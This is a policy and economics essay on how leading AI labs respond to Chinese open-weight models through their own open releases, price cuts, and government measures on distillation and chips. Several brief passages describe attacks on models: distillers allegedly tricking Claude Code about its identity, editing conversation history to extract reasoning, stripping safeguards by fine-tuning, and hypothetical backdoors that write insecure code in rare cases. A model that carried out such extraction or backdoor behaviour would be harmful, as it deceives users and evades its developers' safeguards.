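There were too few launches to detect a small change in their timing. Anthropic's three intervals differ by as much as 21 days, so a launch that K3 brought forward by two weeks would look like normal variation. The record rules out the claims that K3 stopped the leaders from launching models or closed off funding to all of them. It can't show whether they would have spent more, tested longer or launched later without K3.

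### A comparison that could isolate the effect

The best evidence would be the leaders' internal schedules from the day before an unexpected open release. Suppose a leader plans to launch a programming model and a voice model, both in 100 days. A laggard then releases a free model that is good at programming but has no voice features. The leader's programming model comes out after 80 days and its voice model after 95.

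effect of the open release = (80 − 100) − (95 − 100) = −15 days

The programming model arrived 20 days early, and the voice model, which had no new free competitor, arrived 5 days early. Whatever sped up both, such as better research tools, probably accounts for 5 of the 20 days, leaving 15 that the open release may explain. The same subtraction works for safety testing time or the computing power assigned to each project. It would overstate the open release's effect if the leader responded by moving engineers from the voice model to the programming model, because that would delay the voice model.

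Even this comparison would measure the effect of a strong new competitor rather than of open weights in particular, so it also needs closed models that are equally good and cheap. Google's Gemini 4 Argon, for example, launched at a fifth of GPT-6 Astra's API price. If OpenAI changed its schedule as much after Argon as after a comparable open model, publishing the weights would have made little difference to its response.

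Beijing has considered limiting foreign downloads. Such limits could create a cleaner test, because leading labs would face the same rival without independent hosts. Researchers could compare the labs' plans before and after the limits, provided the labs hadn't anticipated them.

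## Open models released by the leaders themselves

A leading firm can respond to a rival's free model by releasing one of its own. OpenAI released two, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025, six and a half months after DeepSeek released R1. Google has released its Gemma models since 2024. Both companies still sell access to their best models and keep the weights private. Anthropic keeps all of its Claude models closed.

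### Why a leader would give a model away

In an email to OpenAI's board on 1 October 2022, Sam Altman proposed openly releasing a model about as capable as GPT-3 that could run on home computers. He wanted to do this before Stability AI or anyone else did. He thought it would discourage others from publishing models of similar strength and make fundraising harder for newcomers. Willison (2026) reproduces the email, which became public through the lawsuit *Musk v. Altman*.

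The email is more explicit about hurting competitors' finances than anything Meta, DeepSeek or Moonshot has said in public. It shows that a leader can also use an open release against companies that trail it. A new developer gets little attention for publishing a model no better than an existing free one, and investors have less reason to fund that developer. But OpenAI didn't publish another open language model until 2025, so the email is only weak evidence of why it released gpt-oss.

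A leader may also want to stop developers from settling on a rival's open model. A company that has built its software around Alibaba's Qwen would have to redo some of that work to switch. OpenAI made gpt-oss compatible with the interface it uses for its paid models, so a developer who starts with the free model can move to a paid one later with fewer changes.

A leader that sells only through an API can't serve customers who have to run a model on their own machines, so it loses few sales by giving those customers a free model.

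The leader may also earn only a small share of its margin from work the free model can do. Suppose simple document sorting brings in $20 million of a leader's $1 billion monthly margin, but $15 million of a smaller competitor's $20 million. A free model that eliminates the margin on this work costs the leader 2% of its total and the competitor 75%.

Political demand for American open models grew after the release of Kimi K3. Microsoft's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (24 July 2026) urges Washington not to restrict open weights, and compares open models to the open-source software that now supports most of the internet and many US military systems. Nvidia and Meta also signed it. OpenAI and Google, which could support the letter's position while still selling their best models, joined within days.

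### How good the free model should be

Developers will ignore the leader's free model if a rival's is better. But if the leader's free model is too good, paying customers will use it instead of the paid one.

Suppose a leader sells 100 million tasks a month, and each is worth $5 to the customer after serving costs. The leader can charge a margin of $5 minus the value per task of the best free model. If its own free model were the best available, it would also gain $60 million a month from cloud sales and later upgrades. It can release for free a weak model worth $1 a task, a medium one worth $2.50 or a strong one worth $4. The table shows its monthly income from each choice, in millions of dollars.

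| Value of rivals' best free model | Publish nothing | Publish weak | Publish medium | Publish strong | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.90 | 410 | 460 | 310 | 160 | Weak |
| $1.50 | 350 | 350 | 310 | 160 | Nothing |
| $2.40 | 260 | 260 | 310 | 160 | Medium |
| $3.90 | 110 | 110 | 110 | 160 | Strong |

Publishing a model that beats the rivals' pays if

tasks sold × (value of leader's free model − value of rivals' free model) < gain from having the best free model

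In this example, the leader benefits from releasing a free model only if it is worth at most 60 cents a task more than the rivals' best. When the rivals' model is worth $1.50, the leader's weak model would attract nobody. Its medium model is worth $1 more than the rivals', so releasing it would cost the leader $100 million to gain $60 million. The leader therefore does better to release nothing until its rivals improve.

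As rivals' models improve, the leader's best choice shifts from publishing a weak model to publishing a strong one, but its income still falls from $460 million to $160 million. In the last row, publishing the strong model recovers only $50 million of that loss. Raising the value of the paid model from $5 to $6 would add $100 million, whatever the leader publishes.

The calculation changes if some customers refuse to use Chinese models. Suppose these customers account for 30 million of the tasks, the best free Chinese model is worth $2.40 a task, and the best free American one is worth $0.90. Publishing the medium model then lowers the leader's margin by $1.60 on each of those 30 million tasks, or $48 million, and by 10 cents on each of the other 70 million, or $7 million. The leader's net gain from publishing drops from $50 million to $5 million. Leading American firms therefore have a commercial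 reason to be cautious about the releases that American policymakers most want from them.

### OpenAI's gpt-oss

After R1's release, Altman said OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history about open source. In February 2025 he asked X users whether they would prefer an open model at the level of o3-mini, then one of OpenAI's newest paid models, or one small enough for a phone. DIGITIMES reports that 53.9% chose the o3-mini level. On 31 March OpenAI announced that it planned to release an open model, a decision Fortune (2025) described as a big about-face. It later delayed the release to run more safety tests.

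OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) announced two models on 5 August. Both are text-only and use a "mixture of experts" design, which lowers the serving cost by using only a few of the model's specialized parts for each token.

| | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 116.8 billion | 20.9 billion |
| Parameters used for each token | 5.1 billion | 3.6 billion |
| Size of the weights | 60.8 GiB | 12.8 GiB |
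| Memory needed | One 80 GB data center chip | 16 GB |
| Closest paid OpenAI model | o4-mini | o3-mini |

The smaller model roughly met the standard in Altman's poll, and the larger one exceeded it. OpenAI had therefore aimed higher than the poll, or at least released something better, while Chinese developers were publishing stronger models, as one would expect from the example.

Both models have an Apache 2.0 license, which lets anyone modify them or sell access to them without paying OpenAI. VentureBeat notes that many Chinese open models use the same license. Amazon, Microsoft and several smaller hosts were ready to offer gpt-oss at launch. OpenAI gave up the kind of revenue share that Moonshot and Meta later sought from large hosts, so competition among hosts could push the price down to the cost of serving the models.

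OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says that training the larger model took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. At $2 an hour, that would cost about $4.2 million. Altman called the model the result of "billions of dollars of research", but OpenAI needed most of that research for its paid models anyway. A leader can therefore produce a free model much more cheaply than a company that has to develop the methods first.

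The announcement makes slightly stronger claims about gpt-oss-120b's performance than the model card does. According to the announcement, the model matched or beat o4-mini on competitive programming, general problem solving and tool use, and did better on health questions and competition mathematics. The model card says its accuracy approached o4-mini's. On multiple-choice questions in 14 languages, gpt-oss-120b ranked between OpenAI's two small paid models.

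| Model | Weights | Average score in 14 languages |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | Open | 75.7% |
| o3-mini | Closed | 80.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Open | 81.3% |
| o4-mini | Closed | 85.2% |
| o3 | Closed | 88.8% |

In *OpenAI's new open weight (Apache 2) models are really good*, Willison (2025) wrote that he hadn't expected open models to come so close to o3-mini and o4-mini. But o4-mini was almost four months old, and Fortune's *OpenAI's open-source pivot shows how U.S. tech is trying to catch up* (2025) reported that OpenAI launched GPT-5 two days after gpt-oss. OpenAI's gpt-oss announcement also recommended the paid API to developers who needed images or built-in tools. OpenAI thus protected its paid models by limiting the free models' quality, leaving out features, and improving its best model.

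Unlike OpenAI's paid models, its open models show all of their reasoning, so competitors can use that reasoning to train their own models. This drawback of open release is harder to limit than others.

### Safety tests that depend on other open models

OpenAI can't withdraw published weights or add protections to downloaded copies, so it tested what an attacker could do with gpt-oss-120b. Before release, it had removed some hazardous biological information from the training data and taught the model to refuse dangerous requests. Its researchers then trained separate versions of the model not to refuse, using biology and cybersecurity data.

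OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that neither version reached the company's "High" level of dangerous capability. Three independent groups of experts reviewed the method. OpenAI also offered $500,000 in prizes to people who found new safety problems after the release.

OpenAI also asked whether gpt-oss-120b would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. It concluded that the model wouldn't, because on most tests at least one existing open model came close to the version that OpenAI had deliberately made more dangerous.

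This second test becomes easier to pass as other open models improve. If every developer relied on it alone, each could release a model slightly more dangerous than the last, and no single release would seem to make much difference. OpenAI's "High" threshold limits this effect because it doesn't depend on what others have published, but no similar threshold limits the commercial pressure in the example.

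### Altman's stated reasons

At the launch, Altman said he wanted to get AI to as many people as possible and enable new research and products. Fortune reported that he also welcomed the prospect of people everywhere building on free American technology that reflected democratic values. OpenAI said in its announcement that free models would help emerging markets and small organizations, and complement its paid ones.

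Wanting developers to build on American models is a defensive motive, since the main alternatives were Chinese, and it doesn't require OpenAI to reduce anyone's profits. The 2022 email makes it plausible that OpenAI also wanted to discourage competitors, but by August 2025 it had little hope of stopping others from publishing models of this quality, because DeepSeek and Alibaba had already done so.

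### Google's Gemma

Google uses Gemma mainly to offer small models that can run where its large Gemini models can't. It released Gemma 4 on 2 April 2026 in four sizes. The two smallest have about 2 billion and 4 billion "effective" parameters and can run on phones, and the smaller one also runs on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap hobby computer. The other two have 26 billion and 31 billion parameters. Google's *Bring state-of-the-art agentic skills to the edge with Gemma 4* (2026) says the models can carry out multi-step tasks on a device and support more than 140 languages.

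Google built Gemma 4 from the same research as Gemini 3. The Next Web's *Google launches Gemma 4* (2026) reports that the 31-billion-parameter version ranked third among open models on Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. The 26-billion version ranked sixth, 11 points lower, which on Arena's scale means it would win about 48% of votes against the larger version. The smaller version uses only 3.8 billion parameters for each token, so it needs much less computing.

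TechWyse's *Google DeepMind Releases Gemma 4 Open Models Under Apache 2.0 License* reports that Gemma 4 scored 89.2% on a mathematics competition, up from 20.8% for Gemma 3. The largest Gemma 3 model had 27 billion parameters. Google thus made its free models much better while keeping them small enough to run on a single data center chip.

Google made its Gemma models easier to use commercially by releasing Gemma 4 under the Apache 2.0 license, which OpenAI also used for gpt-oss. Earlier versions came with Google's own terms, which prohibited certain uses. Google's *Gemma 4* (2026) describes open technology as good for the company, its users and the world, and mentions Android and Kubernetes, Google's free software for managing cloud applications. Both helped Google sell other services. Gemma could do the same for Google Cloud, which offered the new models on launch day (Seroter, *Introducing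 Gemma 4 on Google Cloud*, 2026). Because Google has a larger complementary business than OpenAI, it has more to gain from a popular free model.

According to Google, developers had downloaded Gemma models more than 400 million times by April 2026 and made over 100,000 variants. Downloads overstate the number of users because one company may download the same model many times. Xu and colleagues cite a Hugging Face count of more than 150,000 Qwen variants in August 2026. The two variant counts are four months apart and may use different methods, but they suggest that Gemma is a serious competitor to Qwen among developers who adapt small models. They don't show how many of those developers would have used Qwen if Google hadn't released Gemma.

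### OpenAI's response to Kimi K3

OpenAI didn't respond to K3 with a comparable open model. Its release page lists nine launches between 9 July and 4 November 2026, none of them an open-weight model. But according to OpenAI's release notes, its 80% price cut for GPT-5.6 Luna took effect on 30 July, three days after Moonshot published K3's weights.

A cheap closed model can serve much of the same purpose as a defensive open release. It gives developers a reason not to switch to a rival, and OpenAI keeps the revenue and the data on how they use the model. OpenAI can also raise the price or withdraw the model later. However, a low price does not help customers who need to run a model themselves or who fear losing access to it.

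OpenAI was still relying on an old release for those customers. In August 2026 it used the year-old gpt-oss-120b to demonstrate the speed of its new Jalapeño chip. An open model suits such tests because other chip makers can run the same weights, but gpt-oss-120b had long since stopped being the best one available. Nvidia had the strongest American open model in June, Meta claimed the title in October, and Amazon held it in December.

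James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford, told Scientific American in July that he expected competition to push the leading companies to publish more capable models. Meta has since done so. OpenAI's price cut suggests that a leader with more paying customers may prefer to respond to competition in other ways.

### Why Anthropic keeps its weights closed

Anthropic didn't sign the July letter. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported on 29 July that the company was the only frontier lab to have declined. The flagship models it released that autumn, up to Claude Fable 5.2 in November, were closed.

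Dario Amodei's main objection to publishing a model's weights is that the developer loses control of the model. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) summarizes his argument that the developer can no longer revoke access, update the safeguards or prevent misuse. OpenAI agrees with much of this in its model card for gpt-oss, but considers publication acceptable if an attacker can't make the model too dangerous.

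Amodei also disputes the letter's claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he argues in Anthropic's statement of 27 July, a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while a defense would take years to produce and distribute even in the best case. He wants developers to test whether a model poses such dangers before releasing it, instead of assuming the answer.

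These reasons apply to powerful models. Amodei calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", so his argument doesn't explain why Anthropic hasn't published a small or outdated version of Claude.

Anthropic's business could also explain its choice not to publish its models. It has no large cloud or advertising business that would benefit from a free model, and it earns most of its money from companies and programmers, the customers who could most easily use one. If the leader in the earlier example gained nothing from having the best free model, instead of $60 million, it would publish nothing in any of the four cases. Anthropic's safety concerns and commercial interests therefore lead to the same choice, and its behavior so far can't show which matters more. Publishing an old model weaker than today's free ones would lose Anthropic little money and add little danger, so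 if it did, that would suggest safety had been the main obstacle to releasing newer ones.

### Whether defensive releases changed the race

The leaders' open models have probably changed the race very little. They didn't discourage laggards from publishing, although Altman had hoped in 2022 that they would. Within a year of gpt-oss's release, Moonshot and Alibaba had published far stronger models, and Meta followed in October.

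The gpt-oss models also barely reduced the profits from having the best model. They weren't as good as GPT-5, so OpenAI could keep charging for the difference in quality. The free models helped weaker developers by giving them something to build on, but OpenAI found in its own tests that existing open models were already almost as capable in biology. If the same was true in other fields, gpt-oss did little to narrow the gap between the leaders and everyone else.

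The leaders' defensive releases of open models probably added only slightly to the pressure to improve their best ones. These releases might have moved competition to the top tier by making cheaper models less profitable, but Nvidia, Meta and Chinese developers were already doing that, and OpenAI had been working on GPT-5 well before it published gpt-oss.

A leader could have a much larger effect by publishing a model close to its best, because doing so would also lower the prices other leaders could charge. Google has the strongest reason to consider this, since it has advertising and cloud businesses and depends less on model sales than OpenAI or Anthropic does. It has not come close to doing so yet. The largest Gemma 4 model has about one-ninetieth as many parameters as Kimi K3.

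## How leaders answer open rivals through government policy

A leader that loses income to a free model can build a better one, cut its price, publish a free model itself or ask the government to restrict the rival's model. OpenAI asked for such restrictions in March 2025, two months after DeepSeek released R1, and Anthropic has pressed for tighter export controls. By December 2026 the US government had tightened its rules on chips and accused Chinese developers of copying American models, but most American businesses could still legally run the Chinese model Kimi K3.

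### What a restriction is worth to a leader

In the earlier example, a leader sells 100 trillion tokens a month at $10 per million and earns a margin of $600 million. If a free model forces the price down to $6, the margin falls to $200 million. A rule that kept customers away from the free model would restore $400 million a month, or $4.8 billion a year. Lobbying that costs $50 million would therefore pay for itself, on average, if it raised the chance of a one-year restriction by just over one percentage point.

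Research is a more expensive way to recover the same income. In an earlier example, the next model cost $4 billion and had to stay ahead for seven months to earn that back. A better model also does little to raise the leader's prices on easy work, because customers gain almost nothing from extra quality there. A restriction, by contrast, raises prices across the whole market.

The leader gains less from restricting open models if other closed developers also hold its price down. If a closed competitor would keep the price at $7 anyway, removing the free model raises it by only $1 per million tokens, which is worth $100 million a month. An American rule doesn't bind foreign customers. A restriction also benefits leaders that didn't lobby for it, so each has some reason to let the others pay for the lobbying.

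### What protection does to the race

A restriction on customers restores the prize that an open release took away, but not the leader's capability lead, because other developers have already downloaded the weights and learned from them. The table uses the two-player contest from the section on race models, with the assumption that a release has cut the prize from 100 to 60 and the leader's advantage from 4 to 1.5.

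| Government's response | Prize | Leader's advantage | Effort of each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 1.5 | 14.4 |
| Keeps customers from using the free model | 100 | 1.5 | 24 |
| Slows the laggard's research | 60 | 4 | 9.6 |
| Does both | 100 | 4 | 16 |

The race is most intense when the government only protects the market, with two-thirds more effort than if it did nothing. The race is also more intense than before the release, when each side's effort was 16. Limits on chips or distillation can make the race less intense by slowing the laggard and widening the gap, but they also give the leader a longer lead to profit from, which moves the result towards the last row.

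Both sides in the contest compete for the same prize, but a Chinese developer shut out of the American market wouldn't share in the higher profits there. The second row therefore describes a race among American developers better than one between American and Chinese developers.

A leader with no close rival among closed developers might instead put less effort into advancing if it were protected from open models. In the earlier example, the leader stood to gain $2 billion a year by advancing, or $7 billion once a free model matched its current one. Protection would reverse that increase. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete closely, so the larger prize that protection offers probably matters more. If open models deter investment, as Ball argues, protection would bring some of it back.

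### OpenAI's request after R1

In a March 2025 proposal for the White House's national AI plan, OpenAI called DeepSeek "state-subsidized" and "state-controlled" and compared the danger of building on its models to that of relying on the Chinese telecoms company Huawei. OpenAI suggested that the United States and its closest partners ban Chinese models that violate users' privacy or create security risks, including the theft of intellectual property.

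The privacy argument applies more to DeepSeek's own app, which sends users' data to the company, than to its weights, which a business can run on its own machines without sending DeepSeek anything. The weights also let independent hosts compete with OpenAI on price, so a ban that covered them would have removed more competition than the privacy risk alone could justify. The government's plan, published that July, encouraged American open models and called for evaluations of Chinese ones, but it didn't adopt the ban.

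### Distillation and the evidence for it

The leaders' main complaint since then has been distillation. Kyle Chan (2026), in *Why Washington fears China’s open-source AI*, says nearly all the major American laboratories have issued reports about Chinese companies distilling their models and want Washington to act. Distillation can cost a leader far more than it earns from selling the tokens. At the $50 per million output tokens that Anthropic charged for Fable 5, a billion tokens bring in $50,000, but if they help a laggard catch up one day sooner, the leader in the example loses about $20 million.

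The White House accused China of industrial-scale distillation in April 2026, and two House committee chairmen opened an inquiry into Chinese models a week later, according to MeriTalk's *Congress Opens Inquiry Into Chinese AI and Data Security Concerns*. In July the administration accused Moonshot specifically. GZERO Media's *Open vs. closed* (2026) reports that Moonshot denied the charge and that several researchers doubted it was technically plausible.

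The government gave its most detailed account in September, in an NSA, CISA and FBI advisory titled *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). It accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens through millions of requests. According to the advisory, companies reached American models through a gray market of proxies, shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers, and switched routes automatically when a laboratory blocked one. MiniMax allegedly also tried to trick Claude Code into treating itself as a MiniMax product.

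The advisory calls distillation the "critical core" of these companies' development, but some of its details don't support so strong a claim. It lists the American models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3. The earliest Claude model on the list, Claude 3.7, came out in February 2025, a month after R1. The Claude entries can therefore refer only to later versions of DeepSeek's models, and they don't explain the original R1, whose release shook the stock market. The list also includes GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which were available before R1 came out.

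The advisory says Moonshot trained K3 on a significant amount of data from Fable 5. Anthropic launched Fable 5 37 days before Moonshot announced K3, and had to withdraw it for nearly three weeks of that time. Moonshot could have used the data in the last stages of training, where a few good examples can help a lot, but could hardly have used it for pretraining. Another model on Moonshot's list is gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI had published under a license that lets anyone use it.

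Even if Chinese developers use distillation, it may explain only part of their progress. Ball, who works for one of the companies that complain about distillation, wrote in a post reproduced by onusoz that K3's performance couldn't "be explained away by distillation". Chan reaches a similar conclusion and credits Chinese talent and resources.

The agencies advised American laboratories to detect suspicious accounts, share information about them and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers, but did not ban anything. Altered answers would also harm honest customers whom a laboratory suspects by mistake. Anthropic added its own defenses in October. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, describes one that stops users from editing a conversation's history to extract the model's reasoning.

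Congress has considered penalties in the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved without objection in July. In mid-November, Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, was still urging Congress to pass the bill, arguing that it would give the United States more time to develop its models safely. This is consistent with Armstrong and colleagues' race model, in which a leader takes more care when it is further ahead, but the extra time helps only if the leaders use it for safety.

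何 (2026), in *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新*, reports objections that the bill relies too heavily on violations of a company's terms of service to define distillation. A leader writes its own terms and can change them, so it could partly decide which competitors the government punishes. Critics want the law to require both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction. They also want a public summary of the evidence against each company the government names.

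A second bill, which members of both parties introduced in October, would have a federal agency write guidance on distillation. One sponsor argued that staying ahead is "incredibly expensive" for American companies and that distillation rewards stealing over innovation (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). This is an argument for protecting the leaders' monopoly profits, much like the argument for patents, and it applies whether or not the copied model is dangerous.

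### Chips and the Entity List

Export controls on chips slow a laggard's research but don't stop anyone from using its existing models. Anthropic asked for tighter controls in July, citing unauthorized distillation. Seth (2026) reported the request in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* on the day Moonshot announced K3, so the request wasn't a response to K3.

Chinese companies that can't buy advanced American chips have rented them in other countries, a gap the US government has since partly closed. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) describes a 16 November rule that requires foreign data centers serving companies in China and several other countries to identify their end users. The rule also requires more licenses for chip sales to five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore. But tighter controls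 may work against the leaders, because a shortage of chips gives a developer more reason to publish its weights.

The Commerce Department can also put a company on its Entity List, which requires exporters to get a license to send it controlled technology. The department considered listing several Chinese AI laboratories in 2025, according to an Axios report quoted by Interconnects. In June 2026 a panel from several agencies approved listing DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. The administration was considering listings again after K3, but Zhou found that it had not listed anyone over distillation by mid-October.

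The case of Z.ai suggests that Americans can still use a company's models after it is listed, although Axios' source said that a listing would effectively cut off access. Z.ai's parent, Zhipu, is already on the list, yet Hugging Face's staff used a Z.ai model in July and a federal agency downloaded another to test it. The list mainly restricts what Americans send to a company, not what they download from it. A listing would do more damage to Moonshot's revenue-sharing deals with American cloud companies, which cautious lawyers might end.

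In November the U.S. government added Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba, to the Entity List, along with six companies connected to the data center operator Megaspeed. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) attributes this to suspicions about advanced chips reaching China. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that the rule cites a risk of diversion without alleging that any occurred. The rule doesn't restrict the use of Alibaba's Qwen models.

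### Regulatory risk without a ban

In a post of 17 July, Ball described a way to protect the leaders without a ban. He guessed that the Trump administration would think its best strategy was to create "large amounts of regulatory risk" around Chinese open models. Agencies would issue warnings, such as a Federal Reserve bulletin about possible backdoors, which "needn't be that well justified". Regulated companies would then avoid the models. He thought the government should avoid scaring off the big cloud hosts, because that would push start-ups to less trustworthy ones.

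In an earlier example, a free model that costs 70 cents per task to use limits the leader's price to $1.20. If a warning about a backdoor in that model leads a bank's lawyers to expect 20 cents per task in extra audits and possible fines, the leader can charge up to $1.40, whether or not the backdoor exists.

Ball presented this as a prediction, and there is no evidence that OpenAI asked for it or that officials acted on it. Officials had already discussed similar ideas. According to the report that Interconnects quotes, the White House considered an order letting companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for a breach. In 2025, security agencies also considered an advisory discouraging American companies from using the models. The September 2026 advisory is milder because its recommendations are for laboratories defending against distillation, not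 for users.

### The House report and the law in December 2026

The House Homeland Security Committee and Select Committee on China (2026) went further in a report of 20 November. Their chairmen compare Chinese models to Huawei's network equipment, which Congress later had to pay $5 billion to remove. They warn that a model is harder to trace than equipment, because a company can download, adapt and rename it and build it into other products.

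The report examines the American companies Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. Airbnb's assistant, built on Qwen, handles about 80,000 conversations a day with guests and hosts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Airbnb runs its Qwen models on American infrastructure, and neither it nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer. The leaders lose these sales without the Chinese companies gaining the revenue.

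*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists some of the report's 12 recommendations. The chairmen want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, evaluate the models systematically, and require a record of which models a product contains. They also want an American open-weight initiative, which would replace Chinese price competition with American competition, so OpenAI and Anthropic wouldn't benefit from every part of the package. A bill that Congress advanced in September would similarly promote American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones, according to *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (The Star, 2026).

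None of these recommendations has the force of law. The table shows where each measure stood at the start of December 2026.

| Measure | Who sought it | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on risky Chinese models in the US and partner countries | OpenAI, March 2025 | Not adopted |
| Bans on DeepSeek on government devices | Texas, New York and other states | In force since early 2025 |
| Removal of DeepSeek's AI from Pentagon systems | Congress | Law since December 2025 |
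| Entity List action over distillation | Considered by the administration | No action by mid-October 2026 |
| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act | Members of the House | Through committee, not law by mid-November |
| Limits on renting American chips abroad | Members of Congress and the administration | In force since 16 November 2026 |
| Bar on Chinese models in federal contracts and sensitive infrastructure | House committee chairmen | Recommendation |

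Zhou describes the overall policy as a mix of technical defenses, procurement bans and support for domestic competitors. An American company with no government contracts could still download a Chinese open model, adapt it and sell products built on it.

### The security case

The strongest evidence for restrictions concerns cyberattacks. According to the House report, an American developer found in September that Zhipu's newest open model could build complete cyberattacks on its own about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Anyone can remove the safeguards from Zhipu's model with a few thousand dollars of computing. A competitor of Zhipu made the comparison, but the government's standards agency also judged the model the most capable open model so far at cyber tasks.

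The House report also cites attacks on several South Korean banks and other financial institutions in September and October. Public reports say the attacker used a security-testing tool developed in China and powered by a DeepSeek model. The developer of a closed model could at least have cut off the attacker's account, which supports Amodei's objection to publishing powerful models.

The House report warns that a Chinese model might also behave differently from an American one in ways that ordinary tests don't detect. For example, a developer could train a model to write insecure code only in rare circumstances. The damage would be worst in a power grid or a defense contractor's systems, so a government can reasonably keep the model out of those systems without proof of a backdoor.

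Mahmood, who testified to the Select Committee in April, argued more broadly that stolen American technology supports China's economy and military. That justifies action against theft and chip smuggling, but not stopping an American company from using a model to answer guests' questions.

### The case that restrictions protect incumbents

A rule that binds American customers does little to stop attackers, because neither the hackers who broke into the South Korean banks nor a hostile government would obey it. Law-abiding businesses would obey it and have to buy from someone else. Some would switch to American open models, but many would pay OpenAI or Anthropic more.

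Interconnects adds that restrictions could leave American defenders worse equipped than attackers. American closed models refuse many cybersecurity tasks, while attackers elsewhere could use Chinese open models to probe American systems. Hugging Face's switch to a Z.ai model after the July breach partly supports this argument. The leaders could weaken it by giving vetted defenders models that refuse less, and an American open model as good as the Chinese ones would answer most of it.

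More than 20 companies made the competitive argument in the letter of 24 July. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, promoted it in his first post on X (Constantin 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*). The signatories warned that restrictions would leave "critical technology in the hands of a few providers" (quoted by GZERO Media). They also have commercial motives, since Nvidia and Microsoft profit when companies run open models. Zuckerberg's opposition to a ban on Chinese models is more persuasive because a ban would help Meta's own open models.

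Chow (2026), in *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*, reports a concern in the letter that restrictions could drive more users to Chinese systems. This concern applies to limits on American open models rather than Chinese ones, so OpenAI could sign the letter without contradicting its 2025 submission, which objected to models from China.

Thompson would go further than the letter and permit distillation. Terms of service that forbid it restrain American companies with reputations to protect more than foreign companies that use proxies. Permitting it would let American open developers learn from the best closed models too, and so add to the competition that Chinese developers now provide. But it would shorten the leaders' lead and make it harder for them to pay for the next model.

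None of this proves that the leaders are insincere. Anthropic would want tighter chip controls whether it feared Chinese military AI or only wanted a longer lead. Its motives would be easier to judge if it had to choose between safety and profit, for example by deciding whether to support a rule that let safe Chinese models compete with Claude but delayed Claude's release until it passed the same tests.

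### How to test a proposal

A restriction is easier to defend on safety grounds if it applies to every model with the same dangerous ability. The table compares three rules.

| Model | Rule based on dangerous ability | Rule based on openness | Rule based on Chinese origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese open model that can build cyberattacks | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Small Chinese open model that summarizes support cases | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
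| American open model that can build cyberattacks | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| American closed model that can build cyberattacks | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |

Rules based only on openness or origin cover the harmless model in the second row and miss at least one dangerous model, so they would protect the leaders' sales without a matching gain in safety. A rule based on what models can do could still treat dangerous models differently. It might require a closed developer to monitor its customers and an open developer, which can't monitor its users, to delay publication.

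A model's country of origin can still matter when it creates a risk, such as a hidden instruction that a developer added under pressure from its government. The rule should then depend on where the model runs and what it could damage. The House chairmen's proposed ban comes fairly close to such a rule, because it covers federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure rather than the whole economy. It would be easier to defend if contractors could still use a Chinese model for harmless work on an isolated machine.

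Ball's warnings would fail this test if agencies issued them without evidence. A bulletin would pass if it identified a specific backdoor, the affected versions and a way for others to reproduce the finding. Most such evidence has to come from testing. Interconnects calls for evaluators independent of the companies with the most money at stake, because developers have reason to exaggerate their own models' abilities and the risks of their competitors' models.
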